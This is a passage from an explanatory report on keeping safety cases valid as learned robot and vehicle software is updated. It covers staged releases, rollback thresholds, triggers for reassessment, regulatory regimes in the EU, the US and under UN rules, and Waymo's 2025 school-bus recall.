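If the developer has mathematical proofs about a network, engineers may be able to reuse some of them after retraining. They check whether each proof has enough margin to cover the change in the weights, and redo only the proofs that don't. For example, the two-weight detector from the previous section reports a person if the total is at least 0.5, and retraining lowered its weight for bright vests from 1.0 to 0.8.

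| Person in a bright vest | Old total | Spare margin | Largest possible drop | Old proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, vest score 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 | Still holds |
| Kneeling, vest score 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | Has to be redone |

Redoing the second proof would show that the detector now misses the kneeling worker. In a real network, each layer passes its changes on to the next, so the largest possible drop grows quickly and may exceed every margin. If it does, engineers have to verify the whole network again. Even a complete set of proofs would cover only the stated range of images, and there is no known formula for every way a kneeling person can look.

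### Releasing in stages

After 3,000 clean encounters, detector 1.1 has still never controlled a robot in the cold store, so the operator first removes the speed cap from only one robot. Someone walks beside it with a stop button for 100 encounters. If the robot slows down every time, the operator removes the cap from the other four.

The developer decides beforehand on a *rollback threshold*, the number of misses that ends the release. The next table gives the chance of a rollback within the first 500 encounters, about a month's work, for three possible miss rates.

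| Misses that trigger a rollback | Old fault remains (1.2%) | Exactly at the limit (1 in 1,000) | Well within the limit (1 in 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 39% | 10% |
| 2 | 98% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 94% | 1.4% | 0.02% |

A threshold of two misses would almost certainly catch a failed repair and would rarely interrupt a good release. It is lower than the four misses per area that suited routine monitoring because the operator is now watching one area instead of 40 and has a specific reason for doubt. Any contact with a person triggers an immediate rollback.

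The rollback also has to restore the speed cap, because detector 1.0 still has the original fault. The operator should rehearse the procedure and confirm from the files' fingerprints that every robot has the old detector and encoder again.

The acceptable level of uncertainty at release is open to dispute. Koopman and Wagner argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) that pre-release testing may never settle whether a self-driving car is safe. They would allow a release if the expected safety is acceptable and the developer can be relied on to reduce the remaining uncertainty quickly afterwards. Bishop and colleagues, as summarised by Salako and Muhammad, tie each stage of a deployment to a cautious prediction of failure-free operation over a limited period, so exposure grows only as evidence accumulates.

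Both proposals depend on the developer slowing or stopping the release when results are poor. In the warehouse, the scanner limits the harm from a miss and the developer could test C2 fully before release, so the developer has no good reason to release detector 1.1 on less evidence.

### Checking that the repair worked

Two weeks after the full release in the cold store, the robots have encountered about 250 people there. If M3 has logged no misses, the old fault is probably gone. Confirming C2 from field data alone would take another five and a half months.

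This check works only if the conditions that caused the fault still occur. If the cold-store workers have started wearing their hoods down, detector 1.0 might have had no misses in the same two weeks. Reviewers should count how many encounters involved a raised hood and a turned back, and extend the check if there were too few.

They also have to keep counting unnecessary slowdowns separately from misses. Salako and Muhammad show that if a record gives only the total number of failures, anyone who later assesses the software's safety has to guess how many were of each kind, and even guesses meant to be cautious can make the software look safer than it is.

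The monitors also need to change, as Picardi and colleagues expect after an update. Each side of the cold-store door now has a different detector, so the same coat is required on one side and forbidden on the other, and staff have to check the two areas separately. M2's monthly clothing check is also too infrequent, because someone can carry a coat through the door in seconds. The operator adds a camera at the door and has staff review its images each day.

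## When the whole system should be assessed again

After releasing detector 1.1, the developer keeps updating the software. Each time, engineers trace the change and renew only the evidence it affects. A *full reassessment* re-examines every claim, including those that no change seems to have affected, and produces a new baseline. It takes far more work, so the developer has to decide when partial revalidation is no longer enough.

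### What a series of traces can miss

A trace follows only recorded links, so engineers will sometimes overlook an affected claim. If they do so in 3 per cent of updates, the chance that they have overlooked at least one after 20 updates is 1 − 0.97^20, or 46 per cent. The error can last for years, because the next trace starts from a record that still lists the claim as sound.

Nancy Leveson of MIT, a prominent critic of safety cases, would expect many such links. In Communications of the ACM, she and John Thomas argue that software connects the parts of a system in unexpected ways, which undermines risk calculations that treat the parts as independent. They add that almost all accidents follow some kind of change, and that systems often gradually become riskier in use. Zheng and colleagues point out that in learned robots, assumptions and information about uncertainty can also get lost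 wherever one part passes its output to the next.

Leveson and Thomas also say that many, if not most, software-related accidents happened while the software was meeting its requirements. This is a serious problem for change impact analysis, which checks whether C2 is still true but not whether it is still the right claim. Suppose warehouse staff start riding scooters at 5 m/s. A scooter covers 4 m in 0.8 seconds, but the robot may need 1.5 seconds to slow down, so it could satisfy C2 in every encounter and still hit someone.

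### Defending a conclusion already reached

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that the inquiry found that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 had all contributed.

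The aircraft had a safety case that took nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people who wrote it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that the original manufacturers wrote it without involving staff at the aircraft's home base. The safety case left 40 per cent of the risks unresolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. He calls such documents self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them argue that a machine is safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe.

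The same error can occur in the assurance loop. An engineer who has written "no effect" beside a link several times may stop looking closely, and a year without an accident can seem like proof that the earlier decisions were right. Auditors may miss this if they check only that each trace followed the procedure. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who complained that audits "chase paper trails" and seldom check whether the safety case itself is adequate.

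However, the Nimrod safety case covered the whole aircraft and still missed the main danger. A full reassessment of a robot can fail in the same way, which is a good reason to bring in people who don't assume that the robot is safe.

### The replies

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, states that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, a defender of safety cases who helped to regulate North Sea oil platforms, disputes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He says that she gives no source and that published North Sea data do not support her statement. But he agrees with her that *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it, is a real problem. He thinks regulators should counter it by challenging safety cases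 rigorously.

Leveson (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, argued that a prescribed process avoids confirmation bias because developers don't choose what to show the regulator. In the same thread, Ladkin (2014) asked why the people who certify civil aircraft would not have the same bias. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems and saw no systematic bias, though this is only one person's experience. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, say the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, but note that the alternatives are just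 as hard to evaluate.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes that each time developers extend their safety argument, they look for reasons it could be wrong. They respond to each of these challenges by rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, adding evidence, or planning a monitor. In Hawkins's example, the developers of an insulin pump have listed low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection as hazards. When they look for challenges, they find that patients had allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps, so they add allergic reaction as a fourth hazard. The example is simplified, and Hawkins leaves tests by independent developers to future work.

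Hawkins still wants outsiders to review the result, because they may know of failures elsewhere and notice assumptions that nobody wrote down. He also recommends periodic reviews throughout the system's life. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, which he called "invaluable", but renaming them "Risk Cases" and giving front-line staff a major role in writing them. Leveson and Thomas consider after-the-fact assurance infeasible for large, complex systems, so repeated certification would not satisfy them either. They want engineers to design safety in, trace hazards to the code, and watch for early signs of dangerous change.

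There is therefore a strong case for occasionally assessing the whole system afresh, although nobody in this debate has measured how many faults this finds. There is much less reason to do so after every update.

### How small losses add up

Partial revalidation can also let a robot get slowly worse. Suppose the baseline detector misses 1 person in 3,000, and each update raises the miss rate by 10 per cent. After ten updates, the miss rate is about 2.6 times the baseline (1.1^10).

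| Updates since the baseline | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the baseline | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1 in 2,727 |
| 5 | 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 1 in 1,863 |
| 10 | 1.1 times | 2.6 times | 1 in 1,157 |
| 12 | 1.1 times | 3.1 times | 1 in 956 |

The twelfth update makes C2 false, although no single update did much damage. This case is pessimistic because real updates will also bring improvements, but a developer who compares each version only with the last could not rule it out. The developer would need about 3.9 million encounters with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent rise in separate tests, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. All 50 robots together would take more than a year to collect that many for one version.

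Comparing the tenth update with the baseline is much easier because the difference is larger. About 26,000 encounters with each version would be enough, and the full fleet would have those in less than three days. The developer should keep a working copy of the baseline detector and run it in shadow mode on the same encounters as the current one. The old test results can't replace this comparison, because clothing and lighting may have changed since those tests.

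The developer also needs a limit on the total loss. If the limit is 1.5 times the baseline's rate of missing people, the fifth update in the table exceeds it. The baseline has to stay fixed until the next full assessment. If engineers reset it after each release, they will again be comparing each version only with the one before it.

C2's limit gives some protection, because the tenth version would have only a 7 per cent chance of getting through a new test of 3,000 encounters without a miss. But it gives no protection if the developer skips the test because the new version seems no worse than the last. Other measures, such as unnecessary slowdowns, may have no fixed limit.

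### How a test set wears out

Reusing the same recordings can hide such a decline, because a test set loses value each time its results influence the next version. One reason is that the developer may choose a version that scored well by luck. Suppose the developer has 10,000 recorded encounters and trains 20 detectors that all miss 1 person in 1,000. Each should miss about ten people on the recordings, but the best of the 20 has a 75 per cent chance of missing five or fewer. If it does and the developer picks it, it will appear at least twice as good as it is, because it will still miss about ten people in 10,000 new encounters.

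The developer may also fit the detector to the test without training on the test images. For example, the two misses in the E1 recordings led the developer to collect more images of kneeling workers. If the next version finds those two people, that is little evidence that it can find people in other postures. Over many updates, the detector may become good at everything in the recordings while its weaknesses elsewhere remain.

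The developer can restore the test's value by using new encounters, which no earlier version could have influenced and which reflect how people dress and work now. This takes time, however, as E1 took six weeks.

A cheaper option is for an independent assessor to withhold the test recordings and tell the developer only whether a detector passed. Each result still reveals a little about the recordings, so the assessor has to limit the number of attempts. For example, the assessor could allow up to ten attempts, stopping at the first pass, and divide the 5 per cent allowance equally among them, as in a sequential test. Each attempt then has a risk of 0.5 per cent, which requires −ln(0.005)/0.001, or about 5,300, encounters without a miss instead of 3,000. After a pass or ten failures, the assessor replaces the recordings.

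The developer can still use recordings that engineers have already used many times to look for regressions, because any regression found is a real fault. Finding none is weak evidence that the system is safe.

### Triggers for a new baseline

The developer should write down the triggers before any update is waiting for release, so that a deadline doesn't influence the choice. These six are a reasonable set for the warehouse, but regulators may have their own definitions of a change that needs new approval.

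| Trigger | Why partial work may not be enough | What a full reassessment costs |
|---|---|---|
| A new architecture or sensor | It can change how parts fail together, such as the camera and the scanner | Most sensing tests start again, so the developer may put off buying a better sensor |
| A new kind of environment, such as an outdoor yard | The original hazard analysis covered only indoor aisles | The robots can't start work there until the developer has collected local evidence |
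| A shared network retrained from the start | None of the old network's responses necessarily carries over | The developer repeats the tests of every component that uses the network |
| A hazard that no claim covered | The analysis that missed it may have missed others | Staff and outside experts repeat the hazard analysis, and may find nothing else |
| A repeated failure after a fix | The diagnosis, the trace or the test of the repair was wrong | The restriction lasts longer while engineers reopen work they thought was finished |
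| A fixed interval | Traces miss links, and surroundings drift without an update | The developer pays even if nothing important has changed |

Sivakumar and colleagues support the second trigger by quoting a rule that a change in a safety-critical system's operating context requires new assurance. Robots in the original warehouse can keep working during the reassessment if their software and surroundings stay the same. Waymo's repeated failures with school buses are a real example of the fifth trigger.

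The fixed interval is the hardest to choose. If each trace has an assumed 3 per cent chance of missing a claim, the chance that at least one claim has been missed reaches 19 per cent after seven updates. A developer who finds that too high could reassess the whole system after every six updates or every two years, whichever comes first. The developer can replace the assumed 3 per cent with a measured rate by asking an outsider to redo a sample of old traces and count the missed claims.

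A full reassessment doesn't have to repeat every test. If the limiter on the arm still has the same file, hardware and assumptions, the assessor can accept its old test results after checking them. But the assessor has to write a new list of hazards, and should do this before reading the existing safety case, by watching the robots at work and talking to the people who use and repair them. For old systems, Haddon-Cave similarly advises starting from how people operate them today instead of reconstructing the safety case they should have had originally.

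### When reassessment delays a repair

If a full reassessment had delayed detector 1.1 by three months, detector 1.0 would have missed about 18 more of the about 1,500 people the robots meet in the cold store in that time. The speed cap would have limited the danger but slowed deliveries. Where no restriction can contain a fault, the operator has to choose between stopping the robots and leaving people exposed.

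High costs may also lead developers to save up repairs for one large release, which is harder to trace than several small ones, or to describe a major change as minor to avoid the trigger. Someone who isn't responsible for the release date should therefore decide whether a trigger applies.

Engineers can release a narrow repair after partial revalidation, with the full reassessment due by a fixed date. If the reassessment isn't finished by then, the operator restricts the robots again. This arrangement would be wrong for a new sensor, because the evidence for it must be available before release. It would also be wrong after a repeated failure, because the partial analysis has already failed once. After a repeated failure, the operator should keep the restriction until the reassessment is complete.

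## What regulators require when an approved system changes

The warehouse developer chose its six triggers itself, but the law may add others. An update can need an outside assessor's approval even if it passes every test in the safety case, and may not need it even if it makes one of the safety case's claims false. Legal regimes differ in which changes the maker can release on its own, which it has to report, and which need a new assessment.

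### Machinery in the European Union

EU law treats a warehouse robot as a machine. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces a 2006 directive. Retailers can keep selling machines that were lawfully on the market before that date.

The regulation requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. A change counts as one only if it meets all four of these conditions:

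- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong.

Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties and must repeat the *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the safety requirements. Consumers who change their own machines for their own use are exempt. Suppose the warehouse operator fits a longer arm, and the limiter in C3 needs a new protective device and new control software to keep the arm away from people. The operator is now legally the robot's manufacturer. If the robots work together as one installation and the new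 arm affects the safety of only one of them, the operator can limit the assessment to that robot.

On a literal reading of this definition, an update that makes C2 false may not be a substantial modification. If the developer installed detector 1.1 in the main aisles, for example, it might increase the risk to kneeling workers. But the developer is the manufacturer and planned the update, and the existing speed cap might be enough protection without a new device. Unlike a claim record, the definition depends on the protection a change makes necessary rather than the evidence it invalidates. It also does not specify when the manufacturer must have planned the change.

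The developer still can't release an unsafe update. Manufacturers must account for design changes so that later machines in the series comply, and must keep their declaration of conformity up to date. If they have reason to believe that machines already on the market do not comply, they must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them. If those machines also put people at risk, they must immediately inform the national authorities.

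The manufacturer also needs an outside assessor, called a *notified body*, for safety functions performed by safety components or embedded systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The outside assessment of an embedded system does not cover the rest of the machine. One option is for the notified body to examine and certify a representative model. The manufacturer must then tell the notified body about any change that may affect compliance, and must get an addition to the certificate before relying on it for the changed model.

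It is unclear whether this applies to detector 1.1, because its weights change only when the developer installs a new file, and the European Union's definitions leave open whether such a network is "self-evolving". If it isn't, the detector may still count as a protective device that detects people. The manufacturer can assess those devices itself only if it follows official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The developer should settle this with a notified body before the first release, because the answer determines who has to approve every later retraining.

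### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act also uses the term "substantial modification", but more broadly, because a change can qualify without requiring a new guard or protective device. According to *Recital 128* (European Commission), a high-risk AI system counts as a new system whenever a change, such as a new operating system, may affect its compliance, or when its intended purpose changes. The provider must then repeat the conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current user (*Article 43.4*, myctrl.tools).

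The Act makes an exception for changes planned in advance. When a system continues to learn after its release, changes in its behaviour do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The recital defines this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which the warehouse detector does not do, so the exception may not cover it. However, the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment, so a sufficiently specific retraining plan might be enough.

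It is not yet clear how specific the plan has to be. The EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification when the think tank CERRE published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* in June 2026.

The European Union then changed the dates and scope of these rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws.

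The Omnibus also removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation is now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect specified parts of the AI Act, including those on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

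Those parts do not include the article on repeating the conformity assessment. Unless the Commission goes further, the narrower definition in the Machinery Regulation will still determine when the warehouse robot needs a new assessment. The monitoring and reporting requirements should still bring the law closer to the assurance loop, because manufacturers will have to keep collecting evidence while their robots are in use.

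Another rule could discourage repairs to products that remain directly under the AI Act, such as surgical robots. If a system was on the market before the new requirements apply, the provider has to meet them only after a significant change to its design. The provider can also sell more units of the same model without extra certification. Retraining the network may end this exemption, so the provider has a financial reason to leave a known weakness in place. The duty to correct dangerous products limits this incentive, but it does little to encourage useful improvements that aren't urgent.

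### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed method for planned changes. Medical device manufacturers generally need a new FDA review when a software change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. A surgical robot whose maker retrains its network every few months could therefore need repeated reviews.

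With a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers medical devices with AI-enabled software.

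A plan has three parts, listed in the Federal Register (2024): a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The protocol in turn covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications*. The FDA does not regulate warehouse robots, but a plan for the detector shows how the parts fit together:

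| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer describes | Possible entry for the warehouse detector |
|---|---|---|
| Description of changes | Specific changes that it can test | Retrain the detector to recognise more kinds of work clothing. The camera, the slow-down command and the limit in C2 stay the same |
| Data management | How it collects, labels and separates data | Nobody in the test recordings appears in the training images |
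| Retraining | What may change, and what triggers retraining | The detector's final layers may change, but the encoder it shares with the picking policy may not. Four misses in one area in a month trigger retraining |
| Performance evaluation | The tests and the results needed to pass | No misses in 3,000 encounters in each area where the new detector will work, and no regressions on old recordings |
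| Update procedures | How it releases and monitors the update, and informs users | One supervised robot for 100 encounters, then the other robots. Two misses in the first 500 encounters after full release trigger a rollback |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all changes together | A risk of missing people in other postures, and a limit on the total loss of 1.5 times the baseline miss rate |

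Detector 1.1 would fall outside this plan because retraining changed the shared encoder. The developer would need a new review even for the cold store, where the detector passed every test. If the plan had allowed changes to the encoder, the detector still could not have been used in the main aisles, because it missed two kneeling workers. Relaxing the test afterwards would generally require a new review too, because it would change the plan.

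The impact assessment helps guard against the gradual decline that many updates can cause. The FDA recommends that manufacturers compare the device with and without each change, consider how one change affects another, and describe the combined effect of all the changes.

However, the FDA approves the plan before the tests are run. The manufacturer then tests each new version itself and releases it without the FDA reviewing the results. A harmful change can therefore pass if the plan's tests don't check for it. In the warehouse, a plan written before the regressions appeared might have set a pass mark for detecting standing workers but none for kneeling ones. The developer could then have released a detector that was worse at detecting kneeling workers without breaking the plan. A plan also can't cover a repair that nobody foresaw, so a manufacturer dealing with a new hazard will often have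 to restrict the device while it waits for the FDA to review the repair.

### Road vehicles in the United States

In the US, car manufacturers certify for themselves that each new vehicle meets federal safety standards, and federal law does not require approval before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none yet specifies how well a learned driving system must recognise a pedestrian or respond to floodwater. A robotaxi company can therefore retrain its software and install it across the fleet without asking NHTSA first.

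A manufacturer's main duty begins when it determines that its vehicles have a safety defect. It then has five working days to report the defect to NHTSA, and it must remedy the defect free of charge. For a robotaxi, such a *recall* may require only a wireless software update. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems.

A recall report has to describe the defect, the affected vehicles and the events that led to the decision. Waymo's flood report identified one behaviour, slowing for a flooded lane without stopping, which comes close to identifying a false claim in the safety case. But the law does not require the company to publish its safety case or show which evidence it renewed. Following UL 4600, a voluntary standard, would give the company the links between its safety claims and their evidence. NHTSA does not approve the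 remedy beforehand, but it can open a *recall query* to examine whether a remedy works, as it has done with Waymo.

The system allows quick repairs, but the company classifies them. If it treats a missed pedestrian as an ordinary software bug, it may release the repair as a routine update without filing a recall report. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, but usually only after a crash, a complaint or its own inquiries have revealed the problem.

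### Permits in California

California also requires a company to have a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars on public roads. The permit limits where and how the cars drive. The company needs the DMV's approval to widen those limits, but generally not to retrain the software if the cars stay within them.

The DMV used to have few formal options between leaving a permit alone and suspending it. After several incidents in San Francisco in August 2023, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Two months later, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits.

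Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can instead impose targeted restrictions, for example on particular places or driving conditions. This is the closest legal equivalent to the speed cap in the cold store. A regulator needs less evidence to restrict one kind of operation, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving, than to justify stopping a whole fleet. But if the regulator has only the company's own explanation of the fault, it may restrict too little.

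### Type approval under UN rules

Many countries outside the United States, including EU members and Japan, use *type approval*. An authority assesses a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and the approval covers every vehicle built to that design. If the manufacturer wants to change the approved design, it goes back to the authority, which can amend the approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval.

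UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, applies this to software updates. The manufacturer must have an audited process for working out whether an update affects any approved system. If it does, the manufacturer must contact the approval authority before releasing the update. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release it and keep a record of the decision.

This makes a form of change impact analysis compulsory. It works best when each system has its own software, because retraining a network that several approved systems share may affect them all.

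A broader UN regulation on automated driving is not yet in force. In January 2026, the responsible UN working party approved a draft and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. New UN regulations take effect only after a six-month period for objections, so even if the Forum adopts this one in June, manufacturers could not use it before about January 2027. A companion text is meant for countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States.

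Under the draft, manufacturers would need an audited *safety management system* (the organisation's procedures for finding and controlling risks) and a safety case supported by tests. They would also have to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authority. These three kinds of evidence cover much of the assurance loop. They would not by themselves limit retesting to the affected claims, because each authority would still have to decide how much of the approval an update affects.

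### Industrial robots

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding safeguards. The standard is voluntary and creates no approval authority. In the EU, however, once the Official Journal lists a standard, following it can give a manufacturer a legal presumption that its machine complies.

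The company that assembles the application, called the *integrator*, does a risk assessment and checks that the safeguards work. If someone later changes the gripper, the speed or the layout, the integrator has to revisit that assessment. The amount of new work depends on which hazards and safeguards the change affects.

The standard's requirements suit C1 and C3 better than C2, because engineers can estimate the reliability of a scanner or a limiter from its parts and circuits. A learned safety function needs additional evidence, such as the encounter tests for C2.

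### Aircraft

Aviation law has long limited how much must be reassessed after a design change. EU rules divide changes into *minor* ones, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and *major* ones. A company with the right authorisation can approve its own minor changes, while major changes usually go to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The applicant has to show that the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements, but does not have to prove everything about the aircraft again.

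A significant major change normally has to meet the newest requirements, but even then the areas it doesn't affect can keep meeting the older ones. This is a strong precedent for partial revalidation in a safety-critical industry. However, engineers can identify what a new seat or radio affects far more easily than what retraining affects.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers networks trained before installation and excludes learning during flight. The maker of a retrained network must therefore classify and approve it like any other design change. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. The European Union also used the Omnibus to extend the duty to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing aviation rules.

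### How closely each regime follows the claims

None of these regimes tracks individual claims as closely as the claim record for C2 does. The FDA's plans come closest, because they tie each permitted change to a test and a pass mark. Aviation law ties reassessment to the affected areas, and UN Regulation No. 156 ties it to approved systems. A US recall addresses a single defect, but only after it has been discovered. The AI Act treats a substantially modified system as a new product, and the Machinery Regulation requires the affected machine to be reassessed.

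An update may have legal consequences for the warehouse developer even if the developer finds that it affects no claim. The claim record should therefore also list the approval that relies on each claim and the authority to notify if the claim fails. Engineers can then check an update's legal consequences while they trace its technical ones.

| Regime in late 2026 | What the maker can release alone | What needs notice | What needs a new assessment or approval | What the new work covers |
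|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Planned changes that keep the machine compliant, unless a notified body has to approve them | Non-compliance that puts people at risk | A substantial modification, or a change that may affect a certified model's compliance | The affected machine, or the certified model |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028, with machinery mostly exempt | Changes that don't affect compliance, or that the first assessment covered | Serious incidents | Other changes that may affect compliance, and any new purpose | The whole AI system |
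| US medical devices | Changes in an authorised plan, and changes too small to need review | Serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The tests in the plan, or a new review of the changed device |
| US federal vehicle rules | Software updates that keep the vehicle within federal standards | Safety defects and certain crashes | Nothing before release | The defect named in the recall |
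| California driverless permits | Routine updates within the permit's limits | Collisions | Wider operating limits | The conditions of the permit |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Updates that don't affect an approved system | Updates that do | Those same updates, if the authority requires it | The approved systems that the update affects |
| ISO 10218:2025 (voluntary) | Depends on local law | Depends on local law | A new risk assessment by the integrator if hazards change | The affected hazards and safeguards |
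| EU aviation | Minor changes, if the company has the authorisation | Serious safety occurrences | Major changes | The change and the areas it affects |

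## Two cases: Waymo's school-bus and freeway recalls, 2025–2026

The warehouse example was invented, so its engineers could easily find the cause of their misses with one set of trials. Waymo went through the same steps on public roads in two cases, one involving stopped school buses and the other closed freeway lanes. In both cases it found a fault and updated the software, but similar incidents followed.

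Waymo's recall filings give dates for most of these steps but do not include its internal safety case. The claims below are therefore inferred from the events, and Waymo may word or divide them differently.

### How an update made cars pass school buses

A US school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm while children get on or off. In Texas, where many of the incidents happened, drivers must stop for these signals and stay stopped.

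Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 went into wide use in mid-September. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the release changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars also had an older feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The new method and the old feature combined to cause the fault:

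1. The car stops, or starts to stop, for a school bus with its signals on.
2. Using the new predictions, the software concludes that the car may be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The older feature gives priority to clearing the way.
4. The car drives on while the lights are still flashing or the stop arm is still out.

The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. The filing does not state whether the changed prediction method is a learned component, so this may not be a case of retraining. Change impact analysis would have to catch the fault either way. The claim that a car stays stopped for a bus depends on the older feature not overriding the stop, and that feature depends on the predictions. If engineers have recorded both dependencies, they can see that a change to the prediction method puts the claim in doubt, even if nobody changed the rules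 for school buses.

Engineers can test that claim with little effort by replaying recordings of earlier stops to the new version and looking for any in which it decides to drive on. This works because a car waiting for a bus stands still, so its recorded images don't depend on which version is running. Waymo does not describe its pre-release tests in the filing. It may have run a test like this with too few recordings to reveal the fault.

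### From the first event to the recall

On 22 September, about a week after the release went into wide use, Waymo's field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a citation. Waymo later determined that this was the first known event caused by the fault.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how, on the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near students getting off. NHTSA learned of it from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

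In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate of these events and found the cause. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a *hotfix*, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. Waymo validated the hotfix, then installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

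Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions. On 2 December, its Safety Board considered, among other things, how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, and decided on a recall. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the hotfix, so it did not change how they drove.

The filing mentions no restriction. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the hotfix rollout, and the cars could still pass buses for most of that time. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the usual student pickup and drop-off times, and NHTSA asked whether Waymo had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school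 bus passing* (2025).

Like the speed cap in the cold store, a pause of a few hours on school days would have protected students whatever the cause, but Waymo would have lost service during some busy hours. The case for a pause was strongest in October, when the rate was rising and Waymo had not yet released a repair.

### Incidents after the hotfix

The Austin district had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses since the start of the school year, according to The Robot Report. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo assured the district it had updated the software.

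Those five are weaker evidence against the hotfix than they seem. The district wrote its letter on 20 November, three days after a gradual rollout ended, so some of the five cars may still have been running the old version. Engineers need to know which version each car was running to settle this, which is why the warehouse log includes the detector's fingerprint.

An incident on 1 December is harder to dismiss because it happened two weeks after Waymo had finished updating its cars. The district concluded that the changes had not resolved the problem (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*). Waymo said that week that the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). They could both be right, since the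 updates may have made the failure rarer without eliminating it.

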